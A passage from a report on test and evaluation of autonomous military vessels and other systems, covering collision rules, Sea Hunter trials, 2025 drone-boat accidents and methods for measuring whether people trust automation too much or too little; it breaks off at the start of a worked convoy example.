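The ship that gives way must act early and make a change large enough for the other to notice. The ship that stands on may act once it becomes clear that the other isn't giving way, and must act once the other can no longer prevent a collision alone. In fog, when the ships can't see each other, different rules apply and neither ship stands on.

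The regulations don't define "early" in metres. A captain judges it from his ship, the weather and his experience, but software needs a figure or a formula, and its designers may choose one that suits their own vessel better than the captain's.

Suppose a trimaran approaches a tanker from the tanker's port (left) side, so the trimaran has to give way. The trimaran is nimble enough to turn comfortably at two kilometres and plans to do so, but the tanker's captain would have turned at six. He watches the trimaran hold its course, concludes that nobody is keeping a lookout and turns left to pass behind it. At that moment the trimaran starts its planned turn to the right, into the same water. The two ships are still heading for each other, although the trimaran has arguably followed every rule. A court might well blame the captain, because under the regulations he should avoid a left turn in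 that position if he can.

Leidos, which built Sea Hunter, recognised this problem. In *Developing and Evaluating Safe Navigation of Autonomous Ships at Sea* (2016), its chief autonomy scientist, Touchton, wanted an autonomous ship to avoid collisions, obey the regulations and also avoid manoeuvres that would "surprise or alarm" nearby crews.

### How Leidos tested the rules

Cargo Business News (2014) reports that before Sea Hunter was built, Leidos tested the autonomy software and sensors on a 32-foot workboat. Leidos says it also ran about 26,000 simulations, and that both these and the sea tests used one interfering vessel in meeting, crossing, overtaking and transit scenarios. During 42 days at sea and 101 scenarios, the software changed the workboat's course and speed to stay more than a kilometre from the other vessel.

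*Sea Hunter and Maritime Autonomous Behaviors* (Barton, 2018) describes the company's method. Engineers write scenarios and describe the behaviour they expect, then develop the path planner and run it many times in simulation. Experts review the results, and field tests check that the simulation was right. The expert review matters because the regulations leave so much to judgement.

Leidos also tested its software among real traffic. Shephard Media's *Leidos runs at-sea testing for autonomous vessel prototype* reports that the boat avoided ships it happened to encounter on its route. Shephard Media's *Leidos’ autonomy system completes voyage* reports that a 42-foot workboat travelled between Gulfport and Pascagoula, Mississippi, under the software's control alone, with only a chart of the area loaded beforehand.

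These are good results for a prototype, though they come from its maker. If all 101 scenarios succeeded and were independent, the true failure rate could still be almost 3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a vessel that meets ten ships a day for 90 days might come too close to about 26 of them. The scenarios were also fairly simple. Naval Technology reports that the company left encounters with several interfering vessels at once, and with vessels that behave like adversaries, for later tests. Shephard Media's *Sea Hunter in new performance trials* reports that Sea Hunter itself needed a pilot on board when it first went to sea, and that its autonomy tests were still to come.

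The crew of the interfering vessel presumably knew what they were meeting, so the scripted runs tested the workboat's behaviour but not whether a crew that didn't know would have understood it. Testers could find out fairly cheaply by replaying the recorded tracks in a bridge simulator, putting captains who weren't at the trial in command of the other vessel, and noting when each one reached for the helm.

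### What a one-kilometre gap leaves out

How much reason a captain has to worry as another ship approaches depends on whether he still has a safe way to avoid it. Without one, he has to trust the other vessel and is at risk from it whatever he does. The distance at which the two ships eventually pass doesn't show how much reason he had to worry beforehand.

Take a 200-metre merchant ship moving at 6 metres a second (about 12 knots) with an autonomous vessel coming straight at it at 10. The ship's turning circle is five ship lengths across, a common rough figure, so its radius $R$ is 500 metres. A turn through an angle $\alpha$ shifts the ship sideways by

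$$R(1-\cos\alpha)$$

The captain has to turn through 60 degrees to clear the vessel's path by 250 metres. This takes about 87 seconds, during which his ship advances 433 metres and the vessel covers 870, so he must start turning when they are at least 1,300 metres apart. This assumes the vessel holds its course, and he needs more room if it might turn towards him.

Now suppose the captain waits and the vessel does the turning. If it turns by an angle $\theta$ at a distance $d$, then, ignoring the time the turn takes, the two pass at a distance of

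$$d\sin\varphi, \qquad \tan\varphi = \frac{10\sin\theta}{6+10\cos\theta}$$

A 30-degree turn at 3.1 kilometres and a 60-degree turn at 1.6 kilometres both leave a gap of one kilometre. The early turn comes almost two minutes before the captain's last chance to avoid a collision himself, and the late one about 20 seconds before it. A tester who records only the gap would score both turns the same, although many captains would have sounded the alarm during the late one.

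In a channel 300 metres wide, the ship can't turn to avoid the autonomous vessel, however far away it is. The captain can slow down, but a large ship may need 15 lengths to stop, which is three kilometres here, and once stopped it is still in the way. From the moment he enters the channel, he has to trust the autonomous vessel. It can therefore help him only beforehand, by announcing its intentions while he can still wait outside or by staying out of the channel until he is through. A test should start well before the ship reaches the channel and check whether the announcement reaches the captain in time for him to change his plans.

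### Two accidents in 2025

Two accidents during US Navy work with drone boats show how different a real emergency can be from a scripted encounter. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of a marina at Channel Islands Harbor in California when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the boat and capsized it, throwing the boat's captain into the water. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson says that a preliminary investigation pointed to an "inadvertent command" and that the captain was rescued and declined medical attention. The spokesperson didn't say whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command.

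In July, one drone boat stalled during a separate test off California and another ran into it. Reuters obtained videos of the collision, and two of its sources verified them. The boats came from rival makers, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes one boat adrift and the other approaching at high speed. According to Reuters, the moving boat vaulted over the stalled one's deck.

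The accidents are well documented, but their causes are less certain. An anonymous person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both resulted from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. The Navy and both makers declined to comment. Reuters reports that the Pentagon indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. The pause doesn't prove that this software was at fault.

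Neither accident hurt a bystander, and the towboat captain was working on the exercise. But nobody could see from outside that an engine was about to start in one accident, or that a boat couldn't move in the other. The crew of a larger ship that had broken down would hoist a signal or warn others by radio. Testers should include a disabled boat in the vessel's path and an engine that starts with people alongside, since tests based only on head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters include neither.

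### What mariners and pedestrians do

Mariners are used to automation they control, but a captain can't switch off someone else's vessel. Norwegian SciTech News reports on a survey of 1,789 Norwegian and 227 international bridge officers. The researcher says the officers trust autopilots because they can switch them on and off as they see fit.

In the simulator study *Decision-making while interacting with unmanned vessels*, navigators had a very positive opinion of autonomous ships but still reacted differently to them than to conventional ships in the same situation. The study compared reaction times, changes of course and speed, and how close the ships came to each other. The differences were larger among participants with less training, so a test that used only experienced captains could underestimate how much an autonomous vessel affects other navigators' behaviour.

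*Navigator Responses to Safety Challenges in Autonomous Maritime Systems* adds eye-tracking data. When other vessels behaved unexpectedly, the time navigators spent looking at their main controls and instruments correlated with how long they manoeuvred and with the smallest distance between the ships. One participant's radio calls suggested that the outcome of a call can affect how predictable the other vessel seems. The correlations are preliminary and one person's calls are weak evidence, but radio contact seems worth testing deliberately, with the other vessel answering some calls and ignoring others.

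In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) tested how pedestrians respond to a seemingly driverless car by hiding its human driver inside a costume that looked like an empty car seat. They filmed people meeting the car at a crosswalk and a traffic circle, then gave them questionnaires. The study covered 67 people. Pedestrians reported seeing no driver, yet they dealt with the car smoothly except when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross.

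This fits Razin and Feigh's finding that, for drivers, the empty seat mattered less than the broken norm. It would be rash to apply the result to heavy military trucks, because a pedestrian who accepts one small driverless car may feel differently about a column of driverless trucks.

### Should the observer know?

The simulator study of navigators also pointed to a need for clear identification, especially of vessels that participants couldn't identify. A label would stop a captain from expecting a crew. But if knowing that a ship is autonomous changes how captains react to it, a label also makes it harder for them to treat it like a manned one.

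People who see an uncrewed military boat may also assume that it is armed. In July 2026 the US Navy drove an explosive-laden version of a BlackSea boat into a decommissioned warship during an exercise. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026) reports that the same design is commonly used for surveillance, and that a Saronic Corsair had carried out the first US combat test of a one-way attack boat a few days earlier. Another Corsair had helped to rescue two soldiers after their helicopter went down near Oman, according to Military Times. A captain who sees one of these boats approaching can't tell from its hull whether it is there for surveillance, rescue or attack.

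A label reading only "uncrewed" might therefore frighten him more than no label. He needs to know where the boat is going and how far it will stay from him. The boat could transmit its next few waypoints to his chart display, and testers could check whether he then stops making unnecessary turns. A vessel trailing a submarine may not be free to publish its whole route, but it could transmit a short stretch when another ship comes near.

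### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted an international code for commercial autonomous ships in May 2026. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) says that the code took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary code for cargo ships. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) confirms the voluntary start. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032.

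The code, printed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service, so it doesn't cover Sea Hunter or its successors. The collision regulations have no such general exclusion, so naval vessels still have to follow them.

Navy testers may nevertheless find the code a useful benchmark. It gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones and requires them to follow the collision regulations. Changes of course and speed must be timely, and avoiding one collision must not create another intolerable risk for other ships. Someone must also be able to override the navigation system immediately. The overall standard is the safety "expected of a conventional ship", which is close to Strausberger's comparison with manned vehicles and has some of the same weaknesses. For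 example, a ship could have no more collisions per year than a crewed one and still alarm everyone it passes.

By the 2030s, captains may have met many commercial autonomous ships built to this code and come to expect any uncrewed vessel to behave the same way. If uncrewed naval vessels behave differently, captains will misjudge what those vessels will do.

Identification may also improve. From 1 January 2028, ships may use a new radio data system instead of the present one to broadcast their identity and position. The new system authenticates messages, which makes false identities harder to transmit. Warships, however, can choose not to broadcast.

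### Measuring without a questionnaire

Testers can learn a lot about observers without questioning them. Some of this data costs very little to collect because most large ships already broadcast their positions.

| Measure | How to record it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Passing distance | Broadcast positions, radar or roadside cameras | Shallow water or other traffic may have left no choice |
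| First evasive action | The first turn or change of speed beyond normal wandering, timed against the predicted closest approach | Some captains turn early for everyone |
| Hesitation | A pedestrian who starts, stops and starts again; a ship that reverses its turn | She may be reading a message |
| Radio calls and horn signals | Recordings from the vessel; five or more short blasts mean doubt about the other ship's actions | A captain who thinks nobody is aboard may not bother to call |

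The measures are more informative together. If two captains each pass the vessel at two kilometres, one may have turned away at eight kilometres because he didn't trust it, while the other held his course until it gave way. Their passing distances are the same, but their first actions are very different. Measurements taken while a captain still has a safe alternative also deserve more weight, since in a narrow channel he has little choice about what he does next.

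These numbers mean little without a comparison, and the best one is a crewed vessel of similar size in the same water. In a simulator, testers can also vary the steering and the label separately. Software steers the vessel in half the encounters and an experienced helmsman steers it in the other half. In each half, some participants see a vessel marked as uncrewed and the rest see an ordinary one. If captains keep away from any vessel marked "uncrewed", even when the helmsman is steering, the programme has a problem with reputation or training. The problem is the software's manoeuvres if captains keep away from the vessel it steers even when that vessel is unmarked.

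Testers also need enough encounters to support a claim that nothing differs. Suppose 10 per cent of pedestrians hesitate in front of 200 manned trucks and 14 per cent in front of 200 driverless ones. The difference is 4 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −2 to +10, so the results are compatible with both no difference and twice as much hesitation. Estimating the difference to within 5 points either way takes roughly 325 encounters of each kind. Someone also has to decide beforehand how much extra hesitation is acceptable.

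### People who haven't agreed to be tested

An observer is no longer naive after a full briefing, and even meeting the vessel once makes him less naive, so each person can serve as a naive observer only once. The truck comparison therefore needs 650 different pedestrians, and a town next to a test range will run out of people who haven't already taken part.

Simulators solve most of the consent problem for mariners. Captains can agree to join a navigation study after being warned that the testers are withholding some details, and learn afterwards which ships had no crew. Drivers on a closed course can be told that some vehicles may be driverless but not which ones. That warning will probably make them more watchful than drivers on a public road, so the results may underestimate how much driverless vehicles surprise people.

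Watching ordinary traffic pass a vessel that is already at sea raises fewer objections than steering the vessel at an uninvolved ship to see how its crew reacts. Creating an alarming encounter exposes that crew to a risk they never accepted. An ethics board should decide before the trial whether the exercise counts as research on people and what consent it needs. The usual protections for research subjects fit poorly here, because a tanker captain can't leave the experiment.

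In public, testers can use the hidden-driver method from *Ghost Driver*. A safety crew stays out of sight and takes over at a fixed distance, which must be greater than the distance at which the stranger has no safe option left. In the head-on example, the crew must take over while the distance is still well above 1,300 metres. The hardest cases, such as a vessel that holds its course when it should give way, should be tested in the simulator.

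### Predictable to neutrals, exploitable by enemies

Anything that makes a vessel easy for a merchant captain to predict also helps an enemy who wants to stop it. If a vessel tracking a submarine always gives way to boats on its starboard side, the submarine's navy can keep sending fishing boats to that side. Suppose the detours lose the vessel five minutes of progress in every twenty. At Sea Hunter's top speed of 27 knots, it would then average about 20, roughly what a diesel-electric submarine can reach in a short sprint. On land, anyone who knows that a driverless truck always stops for pedestrians can halt it by stepping into the road.

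The vessel should manoeuvre predictably near other ships, because random manoeuvres would endanger neutral captains first. These captains need to predict only what the vessel will do near their ships over the next few minutes, so the commander can freely vary its patrol route, when it leaves and which submarine it follows.

That doesn't help once the fishing boats have found the vessel. A human captain would notice the same boat crossing for the third time and report it. Software could look for similar patterns, but most of its alarms would probably be false. If 5 encounters in 1,000 are hostile, and the software catches 4 of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the rest, it raises about 54 alarms, of which about 50 are for ordinary boats.

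Testers can pair each harassment scenario with an innocent one that looks the same at first, such as a trawler working back and forth across a fishing ground. They should score the autonomous vessel on both. Because there are so many false alarms, its response also has to be safe for the trawler. It can slow down, keep a greater distance and call its supervisor, but it must keep giving way.

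## Measuring whether people trust the system too much or too little

A merchant captain may trust uncrewed vessels too little and turn away from every one, or trust them too much and ignore one that is bearing down on him. A test that counted only alarmed captains would score the captain who ignored the vessel as a success.

In 1997 the psychologists Parasuraman and Riley named these mistakes disuse (neglecting automation that would have helped) and misuse (relying on automation that isn't up to the job). Strausberger links disuse to distrust and misuse to overtrust, and wants planners to test for both. The aim is trust calibration, a match between a person's trust and the system's trustworthiness.

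Much later work builds on a 2004 review by Lee and See, who describe trust as an attitude, formed under uncertainty, that the system will help a person reach her goals. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) lists the three bases that Lee and See gave for trust: the system's performance, the process by which it works and the purpose it serves. A person can be wrong about any of these. For example, a pilot may know exactly how often her autonomous wingman misses a radar but wrongly believe that it is also watching for missiles.

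A high trust score doesn't show that pilots trust a system the right amount. Suppose pilots give two autonomous wingmen the same average score of 6 out of 7, but one detects 99 per cent of missile launches and the other detects 70 per cent. The pilots are misjudging at least one of them, and testers can't tell which from the score. Testers can avoid this problem by asking pilots to predict how many launches a wingman will detect, then comparing the prediction with the result. If a pilot expects her wingman to detect 19 of the next 20 launches and it detects 14, testers know that she overtrusts it and by how much.

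The Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy includes a tenet called "Warfighter Trust", which aims to ensure trust through training and testing (Mezzacappa et al., 2025). A programme office could easily misread this as an instruction to raise trust scores, and an enthusiastic briefing that left out the system's failures would probably raise them.

### An operator who is right 82 times in 100

Suppose an operator supervises a system through 100 decisions and can accept or override each one:

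| | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator relies on it** | 76 | 14 | 90 |
| **Operator overrides it** | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Her reliance was appropriate when she accepted a correct action (76 trials) or overrode a wrong one (6 trials), which makes 82 of the 100 trials. She accepted 14 of the system's 20 errors (70 per cent) and rejected only 4 of its 80 correct actions (5 per cent). She therefore has a serious problem with overtrust and hardly any with distrust, which the total of 82 does not show.

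An operator who accepted everything without looking would have scored 80, so her supervision gained only two trials in a hundred. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how closely trust follows differences in what the system can do. Her overall rate of reliance is fairly close to the system's reliability, but her trust has poor resolution because she is bad at telling which actions to doubt.

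The value of her supervision depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose she always does the task correctly when she overrides, and an accepted error is $k$ times as bad as a needless override. If each needless override counts as 1, her mistakes total $14k + 4$, compared with $20k$ if she accepted everything and 80 if she overrode everything. Her judgement beats both only if $k$ lies between about 0.7 and 5.4. If an error could kill her, $k$ is far higher, and she would do better to override everything.

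Testers also need these costs to decide what counts as misuse. In Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, people supervised a simulated robot arm that collected objects from shelves. If they let it try, they gained 3 points when it succeeded and lost 4 when it failed. If they interrupted, they scored 0. With a chance $p$ of success, letting it try pays when

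$$3p - 4(1-p) > 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{4}{7} \approx 57\%$$

A supervisor who relies on a robot that succeeds 60 per cent of the time is therefore behaving sensibly. If she lost 40 points for a failure, the robot would need to succeed 93 per cent of the time for her reliance to be sensible.

The table's middle row is hard to fill in during a live trial, because once the operator overrides the system, nobody sees what it would have done. Mangalindan and colleagues count every interruption as a bad experience with the robot, since the supervisor presumably expected it to fail. This is reasonable for modelling the supervisor's state of mind, but it doesn't show whether the supervisor was right. Testers using a simulator can copy the situation at the moment of the override and let the copy run without the override, but in the field they need to plant errors themselves.

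### Failures on purpose

Planted errors are also necessary because a good system makes few of its own. If a system errs once in 1,000 actions, a trial of 200 actions has an 82 per cent chance of containing no errors, in which case an operator who accepted every action without checking would get a perfect score.

However, staging many failures changes what testers are measuring. An operator who sees a fifth of the system's actions fail will soon check everything, which she wouldn't do in service with a system that fails once in 1,000. It's better to give each operator one or two failures after a long run of good performance, and to use more operators.

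The person must also be able to notice the failure. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes pilot runs of an experiment in which a robot guided people through a virtual maze. Some people followed a robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except the exit. Others did not realise that a robot pushing against a wall was stuck. The researchers dropped these failures and kept a robot that took 90 seconds to find the exit instead of 30, and one that stopped in a corner with no exit.

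Testers shouldn't count it as misuse when an operator accepts an error that nobody could have detected. To check whether an error was detectable, they can show a recording of the failure to a few experienced operators on the same display and ask when, if at all, they noticed it. If none of them did, the programme has found a fault in the display, which may well matter more than the trust result.

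Testing for distrust requires correct actions that look wrong, such as a wingman's unexpected but sound turn. If every correct action in the test looks correct, then people rejecting just 5 per cent of them is weak evidence that they trust the system enough.

### The Jian checklist

The best-known questionnaire is a 12-statement checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate each statement from 1 to 7. Seven statements express trust and five express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive. Jian, Bisantz and Drury treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so scorers reverse the distrust ratings and add up all 12.

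According to *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024), the original work on the scale included no check that its scores agreed with other measures of trust or differed from measures of other things. Wright and colleagues analysed 503 completed checklists from 91 people in six Army experiments. The answers fell into two distinct but related groups, trust and distrust, with a correlation of about 0.56. A pilot could therefore score fairly high on both, for example if she trusts her wingman to keep its distance but suspects that it will jam the wrong radar.

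In an experiment that was later reanalysed, 20 people worked with software that identified threats. Average trust was 4.50 when participants had to fill in gaps in the software's reasoning themselves, and 5.16 when the software filled them in using participants' answers. Average distrust was 2.55 and 2.14 respectively. The difference in trust was only marginally significant, and the difference in distrust wasn't significant. A score combining trust and distrust showed a clearer difference, but couldn't show which of them had changed.

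The split isn't beyond doubt. The five distrust statements come first and are all negative, so some of the pattern may reflect how people answer negative statements. (Wright and colleagues also cite a goodness-of-fit test in support, although a significant result, which is what they got, normally counts against a model. Large samples often produce one.)

The checklist also has more ordinary faults. Responses to two of its statements correlate at 0.90, so people are in effect answering one question twice. The weakest statement concerns familiarity, and a pilot can be familiar with a wingman she distrusts. People also get bored. One of the six experiments used the checklist 22 times. Across all six, the researchers discarded 101 of the 604 forms because they were incomplete, gave the same answer to all 12 statements or contained contradictory answers.

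### The short trust scale

The Institute for Defense Analyses developed a shorter questionnaire, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). Four of its nine statements cover whether the person understands the system, including its limitations. The other five cover performance, such as whether the system behaves consistently. None of the nine attributes motives to the machine. The institute found that scores matched those on related questionnaires, among both military-affiliated people and civilians.

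Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, tested the scale against people's actual choices. In an online experiment, 294 people sorted boxes for an imaginary factory, sending full cartridges to soldiers and empty casings to a warehouse. They could sort by hand or leave it to a program called Helper, which was right 90 per cent of the time for half of them and 60 per cent of the time for the rest. Later they had to make this choice for four boxes at a time, with penalties of 1 to 100 points for each mistake.

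The scale did detect the bad program when people used it for single boxes. Scores fell among those with the 60 per cent version and didn't change significantly among those with the 90 per cent version. After the blocks of four, scores fell in both groups. Porter and Fealing suggest that people may have disliked being unable to change their minds after each box. If so, scores also depend on how much control people have.

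But the scores didn't predict reliance; their correlation with behaviour was −0.03. This is weaker evidence against the scale than it seems, because the researchers measured behaviour by how steeply each person's choices changed as the penalties rose. Someone who always used Helper and someone who never did would both have a slope of zero. The stakes were also low, since participants got a dollar for taking part and at most another dollar in bonuses. The share of people sorting by hand was 56 per cent at the lowest penalty and never exceeded 69 per cent at the higher ones.

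*Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"*, a 2025 review of the Jian checklist's use, warns that altering parts of a validated survey can easily undo the validation. This applies to both questionnaires. A tester who drops the distrust statements to save time, for example, no longer has the instrument that the earlier studies examined. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) cautions that surveys written for people or for simple automation may miss what is specific to teams that include both.

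### Toolkits, behaviour and heartbeats

In the institute's metrics for human-machine teams, Wojton and colleagues sort measures of the human, the machine and the team into what each can do, how they interact and what they achieve. They class trust as an attitude and reliance as part of performance, which helps testers avoid confusing the two. They also cite research in which some interventions by a teammate improved results but too many made them worse, so testers can't assume that fewer interventions are better. The measures come from earlier research, but the framework doesn't include pass marks.

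The US Army's approach also combines measures. *Trust Measurement in Human-Autonomy Teams* (Krausman, Neubauer and colleagues, 2022) proposes a toolkit for measuring trust in teams of people and machines. Several of the same researchers documented software for a toolkit called HAT3 in *Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT3) Trust Toolkit Software Development Documentation and User Guide* (Neubauer, Fitzhugh and colleagues, 2023). The Fort Carson experiment, where crews shot well but had little trust in their robotic vehicles, shows why one measure isn't enough. *Human–Autonomy Teaming: Team Trust Metrics—Wingman Simulation Study* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues), which used a simulated robotic ground vehicle on a gunnery range, also found that neither performance ratings nor self-reports captured the whole trust relationship.

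Each measure in a toolkit has to be validated separately. Testers also have to decide beforehand what to do when the measures disagree. For example, crew members who report high trust but check every target by hand may be following a rule that requires it, or they may be overstating their trust to please the testers.

Testers can record behaviour without interrupting anyone. Mangalindan and colleagues estimated trust using only what happened in each trial and whether the supervisor intervened, and their estimates matched what people reported in surveys. But Porter and Fealing point out that people can rely on a system for reasons other than trust, such as boredom.

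Physiological measures have a similar problem. A pilot's heart races in a 6 g turn whether or not she trusts her autonomous wingman. Testers can compare two matched turns, one flown beside the wingman and one beside a human pilot, and attribute the difference in heart rate to the wingman, but that difference may reflect excitement rather than her level of trust. Equipment such as a cap that records brain activity is also awkward to use outside a laboratory, as Mangalindan and colleagues note.

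### The robot that had already gone wrong

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports striking evidence of overtrust from a staged fire at Georgia Tech. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", steered by a hidden researcher, led volunteers one at a time to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read an article. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building rather than the marked doorway they had come in by.

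*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it make mistakes minutes earlier. The researchers also tested other failures in smaller, exploratory studies. R&D World reports that 37 of 42 total participants followed the robot, 2 waited beside it and 3 left by the marked exit. If the 42 include the 26 from the main experiment, 11 of the other 16 followed it. Some people followed its directions even when it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture.

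"Overtrust" accurately describes what happened with the dark room, but it fits the main experiment less clearly. There the robot pointed to a real exit, so the people who followed it accepted a correct instruction from a machine with a poor record. The way they had come in was full of smoke, which may have made it look dangerous. And a robot that can't find a conference room might still be able to locate the fire exits. To show misuse, testers have to stage the failure at the moment when the person relies on the system, as the exploratory studies did.

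The virtual maze produced almost the opposite result. When the robot guided people badly in the first round, their reported trust fell by 53 per cent. Reported trust also correlated strongly (0.745) with whether people chose to use the robot. Timing may partly explain this, because people reported their trust after choosing and may have wanted to sound consistent. The researchers improved the question by adding a third answer, that trust wasn't involved in the decision, after some participants in pilot runs felt that disagreeing meant they actively distrusted the robot.

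The maze and building experiments differed in several ways, so nobody can say for certain why their results differed. The Georgia Tech researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure in the emergency. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) argues that researchers can't assume laboratory results will carry over to real emergencies, and calls for real-world experiments to back up simulations. An operator who rejects a faulty military system when tested at a desk may therefore still obey it under fire.

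Later evacuation results also vary. In Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, about 95 per cent of participants followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit when a smoke alarm went off unexpectedly. But Wagner mentions another team's simulated evacuation in which a robot influenced only about 12 per cent of evacuees. Neither figure alone shows whether people trusted the robot too much or too little, because following a robot is sensible if it guides people correctly.

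### A system that almost never acts

Trust in automatic ground-collision avoidance is harder to measure. The system takes control when it calculates that an aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. Porter and Fealing give it as an example of automation already in military use. A pilot who has lost consciousness can't decide whether to rely on the system, and made that decision earlier when she left it switched on.

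An acceptance rate is useless here because the system acts so rarely. Suppose it makes one rescue in every 100,000 flying hours and one needless pull-up in every 5,000. If a unit's 100 pilots each fly 200 hours a year, the unit will see four needless pull-ups a year and one rescue every five years. An individual pilot would experience a needless pull-up once every 25 years, on average. Most pilots' trust would therefore depend on briefings and colleagues' stories, and most of those stories would be about needless pull-ups.

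A field study would have to follow pilots for years and look for subtler signs. A pilot who switches the system off when the rules let her choose may distrust it. One who starts flying lower after the system is installed may be relying on it to catch her mistakes, which is misuse, but she may also have new orders. Researchers could compare her minimum height on similar routes before and after installation, and interview her soon after any pull-up.

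Testers can trigger the system in flight by giving it a false ground level, well above the real one. The pilot then feels the aircraft take over while she is still high above the real ground. This is safer than diving at a hillside, but she knows the ground level is false, so her calm is weak evidence of how she would react at low level.

### What people bring and what they see first

Strausberger calls people's predisposition a critical consideration in evaluating trust. But in a review by Hancock and others, cited by Mangalindan and colleagues, human characteristics influenced trust in robots less than either the robot or its surroundings did. However, in an earlier analysis by Hancock's group, cited by Robinette and colleagues, even the strongest factor, the robot's performance, had a correlation of only 0.34 with trust. That accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation, so differences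 between people could explain much of the rest.

In the cartridge experiment, 43 per cent of participants kept the same pattern of reliance throughout. Some may have judged Helper correctly at once, and some weren't trying very hard, but many had probably made up their minds before they started. Two thirds used a digital assistant at least once a day. In addition, 120 people quit early, mostly from the groups that were told how Helper worked, so those who stayed may have differed from those who left.

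Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, likewise want testers to study how people develop trust, not just the machine. This requires asking people about their experience and expectations before they see the system. If one squadron's trust score goes from 3 to 5 and another's goes from 6 to 5, their final scores match even though the first learned to trust the system more and the second learned to trust it less. Answering the questions may make pilots more watchful, so testers could give the first questionnaire to only half of them and check whether the two halves behave differently.

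The order of events can matter as much as their number. Mangalindan and colleagues model trust as a hidden state, high or low, that changes with experience. If $b$ is the probability that a person's trust is high, then after each trial

$$b_{\text{new}} = s\,b + r\,(1-b)$$

where $s$ is the chance that high trust stays high and $r$ is the chance that low trust becomes high. Both depend on what has just happened. Suppose, with invented values, that $s$ is 0.95 and $r$ is 0.2 after a success, and that they are 0.5 and 0.05 after a failure. Take two operators who both start at 0.8 and see nine successes and one failure. If the failure comes first, the operator finishes at 0.77. If it comes last, she finishes at 0.41. A questionnaire at the end would make them look like users of two different systems.

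Testers can deal with order effects by giving half the operators the failure early and half late, and by measuring trust more than once. Porter and Fealing suspect an order effect in their results because the penalties came in random order, so one person might face a 50-point risk first and another a 1-point risk.

Trust also takes time to settle. On average, participants in the cartridge experiment reached a steady pattern of reliance at trial 15.4, out of about 49. That average includes participants whose reliance never changed. Those who changed and then settled probably needed 20 to 30 trials, and 12 per cent of participants never settled. A test that gives each operator ten trials will mostly measure first impressions, and a commander who receives one report every six hours would need about a week to receive 30.

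A change in the operator's role may also disrupt a settled pattern of reliance. In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) simulated a vehicle crossing a minefield, varying how humans and AI shared decisions as well as conditions such as terrain and mine density. With the same technical performance, changing the human's role significantly changed the results, and some combinations produced results outside the range between human-only and AI-only. The humans were also simulated. In one arrangement, the human's threshold for stepping in fell after each correct AI decision and rose by 20 per cent after the vehicle hit a mine. Real operators may not follow that rule, so the study is evidence of how such arrangements can behave. Still, testers would be wise to measure reliance again when a person who used to approve every action now only watches.

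### Measures for each relationship

The short trust scale suits a commander or a pilot better than a merchant captain. It includes the statement that the system helps the person achieve their goals, which makes no sense to a captain who only wants the vessel to stay out of his way. Testers can learn more from an observer like him by asking what he expected the vessel to do and comparing his answer with what it did.

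| Relationship | Behaviour to record | Question to ask | Failure to stage | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Commander** | Whether he acts on a report, checks it or sends another vessel | How likely is it that the vessel still has the submarine? Add the short trust scale before and after the trial | A decoy, or a report that is out of date | He makes few decisions, so one person's error rate means little |
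| **Partner** | Errors accepted, correct actions stopped, glances at the wingman | How many of its next 20 actions will be right? Score trust and distrust separately | A wrong turn or late jamming, after a long run of good performance | Workload, physical strain and the order of earlier failures |
| **Observer** | First evasive action, passing distance, hesitation | What did you expect it to do? | A vessel that gives way too late, in a simulator | He may have had no safe alternative, or may not have noticed the vessel |

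## From relationships to a test plan: a convoy worked through

Strausberger recommends that test planners identify each person's relationship to the system, with numbers if possible, and notice when one system has several relationships at once. The second recommendation depends on the concept of operations, which determines whom the system will meet. He doesn't explain how to turn these recommendations into a test. His third example, a convoy of driverless trucks that follow a crewed one, is a good case to try because soldiers, commanders and strangers all depend on the same trucks, sometimes within the same minute.

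### The procedure

The steps below were put together for this report, and the procedure as a whole has no track record. The two recommendations are Strausberger's, and the rest comes from interdependence theory, hazard analysis and research on trust.

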